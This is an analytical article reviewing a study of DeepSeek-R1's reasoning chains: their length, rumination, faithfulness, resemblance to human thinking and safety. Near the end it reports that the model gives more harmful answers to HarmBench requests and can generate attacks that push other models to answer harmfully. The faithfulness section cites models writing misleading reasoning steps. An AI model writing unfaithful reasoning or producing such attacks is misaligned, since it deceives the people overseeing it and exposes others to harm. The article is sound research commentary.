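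The invented text "So the answer is three. Wait, so the answer is three." has 11 words and therefore seven five-word sequences. Only the last, "so the answer is three", repeats an earlier one, so the repetition rate is 1/7, or 14 per cent. (It would be 2/7 if we also counted the first occurrence.) Five words appear twice and "wait" appears once, so the entropy is 5 × (2/11) × log₂(11/2) + (1/11) × log₂ 11, or about 2.55. Dividing this by log₂ 11, which is 3.46, gives a diversity of 0.74.

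Both measures detect loops in which a model repeats the same sentence, as DeepSeek-R1 did on one programming task. They are worse at detecting a thought repeated in different words. In another of the study's examples, a computer restarts partway through a download, and the problem states that the download must start over. The model spends several cycles questioning this, phrasing the doubt differently each time. A person would call that rumination, but few five-word sequences would match. The measures could also mistake sound reasoning for rumination, because a correct calculation may use "so the total number of" in every line.

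*Know When to Stop* (2026) uses a related signal to find loops in which a model "rephrases without progressing". The signal is the greatest overlap in word sequences between different windows of the text, and it has the same limitation, since word matching tends to miss rephrasing.

Length is another problem, because long texts have to reuse common words and dividing by log₂ *N* does not remove the effect. If a chain of 1,000 words and a chain of 8,000 words both have an entropy of 8, the first scores 0.80 and the second 0.62, solely because their lengths differ. A study of human debaters, *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), found a correlation of 0.80 between word entropy and word count, and adjusted statistically for length. Without a similar adjustment, a comparison of rumination in long and short chains partly measures their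 length. This affects the Thoughtology study's comparison of right and wrong answers, because the wrong ones came from longer chains.

### Qwen3 and gpt-oss

The researchers could not tell in the original preprint whether the four stages were common to reasoning models or specific to DeepSeek-R1. For the journal version, they collected reasoning chains from two open models released in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on a standard set of maths problems.

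Qwen3's chains had the same four stages as DeepSeek-R1's and also used "Wait" and "Hmm". They were longer, with a relatively longer bloom cycle, but reconstruction again made up most of the text, and the cycles again tended to get shorter. On one problem, which asks for the sum of three values of a function, Qwen3 reached the correct answer of 14/3 and then checked the calculation several times. On the same problem, gpt-oss calculated the three values, added them and stopped, with no reconstruction cycles. Marjanović and colleagues describe gpt-oss's reasoning as more concise and different in kind.

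Larger comparisons gave similar results. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compared a later version of DeepSeek-R1 with gpt-oss-120b on 242,000 maths problems that both had solved. DeepSeek-R1 used about 15,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response and gpt-oss about 3,500. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) sorted reasoning steps by function and found that 33.3 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's steps proposed something new, compared with 22.5 per cent for gpt-oss. In 53 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 followed one proposal directly with another, compared with 34 per cent for gpt-oss.

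Some of the gap may be due to gpt-oss's reasoning effort setting, which users can adjust. On questions designed to reveal social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) found that gpt-oss's reasoning chains averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort, where many responses had no chain. It found no overthinking at either level. The Thoughtology comparison does not give the effort setting, and gpt-oss might reconsider more at high effort.

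Training probably also accounts for some of the difference. DeepSeek first trained its model on thousands of example chains and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output. It had the resulting model write about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered them heavily, and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then trained a fresh copy of the DeepSeek-V3 base model on the whole set, followed by a last round of reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues warn that this selection may have produced patterns that look like human reasoning, so the model may not have discovered them itself.

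*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* shows that such patterns can pass from one model to another through training on its reasoning chains. A small Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains became more likely to follow one proposal with another than the same model trained on chains from gpt-oss. The bloom and reconstruction cycles may therefore be a style that some models pick up from their training data, and a reasoning model can work without it, as gpt-oss does.

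## What the DeepSeek-R1 study concluded and where its conclusions are open to dispute

Since gpt-oss solves maths problems without reconstruction cycles, DeepSeek-R1 may not need such long reasoning chains. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the model needs chains of some length but often makes them too long. They believe each problem has a "sweet spot", a range of lengths at which the model does best. They also discuss whether the chains show how the model reaches its answers, how far they resemble human thought, and whether reasoning training makes a model less safe.

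### Longer chains and wrong answers

The main test of the sweet spot used the 30 problems of AIME-24, a hard American school maths competition. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 50 chains of up to 32,000 tokens for each problem. The researchers sorted each problem's chains into five groups by length and calculated each group's accuracy. Overall, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. It followed the same pattern when the model multiplied two numbers of 7 to 11 digits. The model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with numbers of more than twelve, regardless of chain length.

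Comparing chains for the same problem is sensible, because hard problems produce both longer chains and more errors. But the researchers did not set the length of each chain, so the result is only a correlation. A chain that begins with a wrong approach may be long because it is wrong, so long chains could have low accuracy even if extra reasoning never caused an error.

Suppose the model finds the right method in 70 of 100 chains and stops at 8,000 tokens. In the other 30, it starts with a wrong method and continues to 16,000 tokens, eventually reaching the right answer in six. Accuracy is 100% for the short chains and 20% for the long ones, but stopping every chain at 8,000 tokens would reduce the number of right answers from 76 to 70.

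Marjanović and colleagues suggest two causes for the fall, and only the second involves harm from extra length. Sometimes the model never finds the right approach. On a problem about circles in a triangle, it tried one formula after another and finally gave 541 as a guess. A shorter chain would have used less computation but been no more accurate. At other times the model finds the right answer and then rejects it. When multiplying 420,107,355 by 931,062,128, it reached the correct product, 391,146,047,934,751,440, but failed to verify it and gave a number about a thousand times larger. The researchers did not count how often each happens. The 32,000-token limit may also contribute, since a chain that reaches it has no final answer and presumably counts as wrong.

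The researchers say that their results are not evidence against test-time scaling, which means letting a model write more before it answers to improve the answer. Its supporters claim that longer chains may solve problems that are too hard for short ones, which is compatible with a curve that rises before it falls. Marjanović wrote when announcing the study that "extra inference time can impair model performance". The multiplication example supports this claim, but the curve doesn't show that such impairment is common.

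Qwen3 and gpt-oss showed the same rise and fall on AIME-24. Repeated checking probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, since gpt-oss lacks the reconstruction cycles of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. A wrong start could also lengthen any model's reasoning chains.

A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers controlled the length. DeepSeek-R1's unrestricted chains averaged 1,388 tokens on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The researchers then cut the chains off at limits between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made the model answer immediately. They could remove nearly half of the tokens without a substantial loss of accuracy, so much of the chain is unnecessary on easy problems. But they report no gain in accuracy from the shorter chains, so this test gives no evidence that the extra text did harm.

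Telling DeepSeek-R1 how long to reason had almost no effect. The researchers requested between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens on AIME-24 problems, and the model used about 8,000 regardless. Raising the request from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened responses by only 5 per cent, and accuracy did not depend on the requested length.

Training worked better. The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on a puzzle in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They added a term for length to the usual rewards for correct format and correct answer:

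$$R' = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{length}}, \qquad R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \big|\,|y| - L\,\big| < 100 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the response in tokens and *L* is the length requested. If the request is for 300 tokens, a response of 350 earns the extra point and one of 450 does not. The trained model kept to the requested length, and its accuracy rose when the researchers requested more reasoning. This is evidence that longer reasoning helps, at least for a small model on one puzzle. But the model remained less accurate than one trained without the length term. When the team rewarded any response under the limit, the model learned to write very short, unhelpful responses.

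Later methods give developers more control over the length of reasoning chains. *BudgetThinker* (2025) periodically inserts markers into the chain showing how many tokens remain, and trains the model to use them. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) says that earlier work on rewarding brevity achieved large savings "with little or no accuracy loss". Overlong chains therefore result partly from how developers train their models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen generally use more tokens than closed ones, though the difference depends on the subject.

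IntuitionLabs' *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (2026), a consultancy's review, reports diminishing returns from longer reasoning and overthinking on some tasks. It recommends keeping the model, tasks and scoring fixed while varying the reasoning effort over repeated runs. To settle the dispute over the sweet spot, researchers could also take unfinished chains on hard problems, stop a random half and let the rest continue. If the chains that continued did worse, the extra length would be the cause.

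### Losing track of long texts

Long chains also add to the text a model has to keep track of. The team hid one invented fact in each of 100 texts of 120,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1 found 95 of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, found all 100. In one failure, DeepSeek-R1 broke off its chain and began a Java programming lesson in Chinese.

On questions that required reasoning over several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 58 per cent for Gemini. On a programming test, they scored 38, 22 and 42 per cent respectively. Reasoning training may explain the improvement over DeepSeek-V3, but it did not make up for Gemini's better handling of long texts.

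The researchers also tested whether the model could recall information from its own chain of reasoning. They asked it to state a historical fact, solve ten maths problems and then repeat the fact. In 30 per cent of 50 attempts, it did not state a fact at the start. It recalled the fact in nearly 85 per cent of the others.

### Whether the chain shows how the model reached its answer

A reasoning chain is faithful if it reflects what determines the model's answer. Marjanović and colleagues also use "faithfulness" to mean that an answer follows the text the model was given, and most of their figures measure this second property.

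They gave DeepSeek-R1 100 questions with false passages written by GPT-4o-mini, and it gave the false answer 78 per cent of the time. When a passage stated that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo, the model noted in its chain that Oslo is too far south but still answered "Oslo", following the text as it had with the passage about veins. The researchers conclude that the model recognises the conflict and explicitly chooses to follow the passage.

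DeepSeek-V3 followed the false passages equally often without a long reasoning chain, so the natural reading of DeepSeek-R1's chain may be wrong. Perhaps both models tend to follow the text they are given, and DeepSeek-R1's chain adds a justification that does not affect the answer. The passages were also synthetic, so, given the DRUID results, the 78 per cent figure may not apply to ordinary searches.

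In another test, the team gave the model 32 short excerpts from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and a new one to label, without any instructions. They then made more and more of the example labels wrong.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy | Average chain length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 |
| 25% | 94% | 769 |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 |

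The model scored 6 per cent because it had worked out that the labels were reversed, and accuracy here means agreement with the true sentiment, so the score is not really a failure. Its reasoning chains were longest when three-quarters of the labels were wrong and no simple rule fit the examples. In one of these chains, the model settled on the theory that a text was positive if it contained an even number of e's. The chain lengths suggest that the reasoning has some function, because there is no obvious reason for chains written only for show to grow as the rule becomes harder to find.

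The drawing experiments are the best counterevidence, because they include cases where the model's answer did not simply come from its visible reasoning. The team asked for pictures made of text characters, such as a dog, a house and a lacrosse stick. The model divided each object into sensible parts and drew several drafts, but it usually started again instead of improving a draft. The final picture often differed from the last draft in the reasoning chain, even when the model had labelled that draft as final. For a cross between an elephant and a snake, the chain contained no drafts. The researchers acknowledge that drawing with text is difficult, but the model should have been able to copy a finished draft.

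The model often expressed confidence in a result and then checked it again, so its statements of confidence were also an unreliable sign of when it would stop. This finding comes from reading the model's reasoning chains, and the study does not report how often this happened.

On questions about cultural values, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning in English but often none in Chinese. Its Chinese answers gave more weight to the group and to hierarchy than its English ones. When asked in Chinese whether one fictional country should share clean-energy technology with another, it brought up China's policies, although the question did not mention China. On a test of moral reasoning scored from 0 to 100, where higher scores reflect more universal principles, DeepSeek-R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. GPT-4 had scored about 56 and 49 in earlier research.

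Marjanović and colleagues say that stronger claims about faithfulness need deeper investigation. They cite research by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 sometimes wrote plausible but misleading steps on difficult problems. Researchers could test faithfulness directly by editing the chains. In the Norway example, they could replace the sentence that defers to the passage with one that rejects it. If the model still answered "Oslo", the original sentence probably did not determine the answer.

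Reasoning chains may also reveal less about some newer models. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Even a faithful chain would then record only part of the model's reasoning.

### Comparison with human thinking

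Garden-path sentences mislead readers at first. In "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion", most people initially take the memo to be what the secretary typed. The team paired 114 such sentences with clearer versions and asked DeepSeek-R1 a question about each. Its reasoning chains were typically 200 to 300 tokens longer for the garden-path versions.

Chain length also had a correlation of −0.54 with human accuracy on the garden-path questions. The model tended to write more where people made more mistakes, even though DeepSeek did not train it specifically to parse difficult sentences. But the correlation was slightly stronger for the clearer versions, at −0.60, so the model may be responding to whatever makes a question hard in general rather than specifically to the garden-path effect. The people in the comparison also had only five seconds to answer.

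The team found a bigger difference with sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sound fine until we try to work out what they mean. On average, these produced reasoning chains over 1,000 tokens longer than ordinary versions with "than boys did".

The model behaves unlike people on the ordinary versions. It used about 1,000 tokens on many of them and about 3,000 on some, repeatedly switching between possible answers. For one easy sentence from the garden-path test, it considered at length whether a verb was transitive, which English speakers can settle without thinking about grammar. Some of this switching may reflect uncertainty about what the researchers wanted, because a question like "Who graduated from high school last year?" has several acceptable answers.

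Tests on physical problems showed a similar contrast, with the model's equations usually right but its pictures usually wrong. In one test, the team asked for a series of text pictures of one pool ball hitting another. In its reasoning chain, the model gave the moving ball a velocity of (4, 1) and the line between the balls a direction of (12, 3), then calculated the collision using square roots of 153. But (12, 3) is three times (4, 1), so the hit is head-on. A pool player would see at once that the first ball stops and the second moves off at the same velocity.

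*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models with people on a task in which players discover new elements by combining old ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance but tried more new combinations that failed, which suggests less effective exploration. The researchers describe their test of DeepSeek-R1 as a quick check.

Others see a closer relationship between LLMs and humans. The podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Preposterous Universe, 2026) discusses their similarities. Its host, Sean Carroll, objects that even if a model's output were indistinguishable from a person's, we would still have to ask whether the same process produced it. The sentence experiments leave that question open because they compare the length of a model's reasoning chains with people's accuracy.

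Marjanović and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as "System 1.5", between the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2". They chose the label because the model works through problems slowly but is poor at choosing an approach and monitoring its progress. The label is a useful summary of those faults, but it is not a measurement. People also lose track and repeat themselves when thinking slowly, and the study sets no standard for what would count as System 2 in a model. A better test of whether the model's reasoning resembles human thinking would give people and several models the same sentences and questions, without a five-second limit, and compare people's reading times with the lengths of the models' reasoning chains. The case for a resemblance would be stronger if the model's loops disappeared when the questions had one clear answer.

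### Reasoning training and harmful answers

To test safety, the team gave four models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used another model, Llama Guard, to judge the answers. Llama Guard flagged 30 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers as harmful and 18 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's. For two much smaller models, it flagged 13.5 per cent (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.5 per cent (Gemma 2 9B). The study also found that DeepSeek-R1 could produce attacks that made other models, including safety-trained ones, more likely to give harmful answers.

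DeepSeek-R1 gave 60 harmful answers and DeepSeek-V3 gave 36. Judging by the percentages for each category, half of this 24-answer gap came from only 28 requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs, where DeepSeek-R1 gave 13 harmful answers and DeepSeek-V3 gave one. Both models gave many harmful answers on cybercrime and misinformation, and the gap there was much smaller. The overall difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but a test with a different mix of topics could produce a much larger or smaller one.

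It is less clear whether reasoning training caused the difference. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 from the same base model, but their training differed in more than reasoning, and their safety training may have differed too. Marjanović and colleagues call the result unsurprising because DeepSeek-R1 had not had extensive safety training. They say only that it raises questions about the safety effects of reasoning training.

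Concern is still reasonable. DeepSeek-R1's last stage of training included some safety training, but the model still gave more harmful answers than DeepSeek-V3. Learning to work persistently towards an answer could plausibly weaken a habit of refusing. To test this, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model on the same safety data, give only one of them reasoning training, and compare their answers. The study's later comparison with Qwen3 and gpt-oss covered only maths, so it does not show whether the problem extends to newer reasoning models.

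### The authors' reservations and Marjanović's public statements

The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small and that some findings rest on reading a few reasoning chains by hand. They expect larger studies to find broadly the same things. This is more likely to hold for AIME-24, with 1,500 chains, than for the drawings, which covered four single objects and six hybrids. They also note that they studied mainly one model. Because DeepSeek has not disclosed its training data, they could not trace most of the behaviour to a cause.

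Marjanović has mostly used Bluesky to share research. The posts about this study summarise its findings on chain structure, length and safety, and do not discuss AI policy or the wider risks of AI. Marjanović has also discussed the study on a podcast, including overthinking and chains in which the model keeps repeating the same sentence. The paper's recommendations, which include better monitoring of a model's own reasoning and more varied strategies, are the joint view of its 17 authors.
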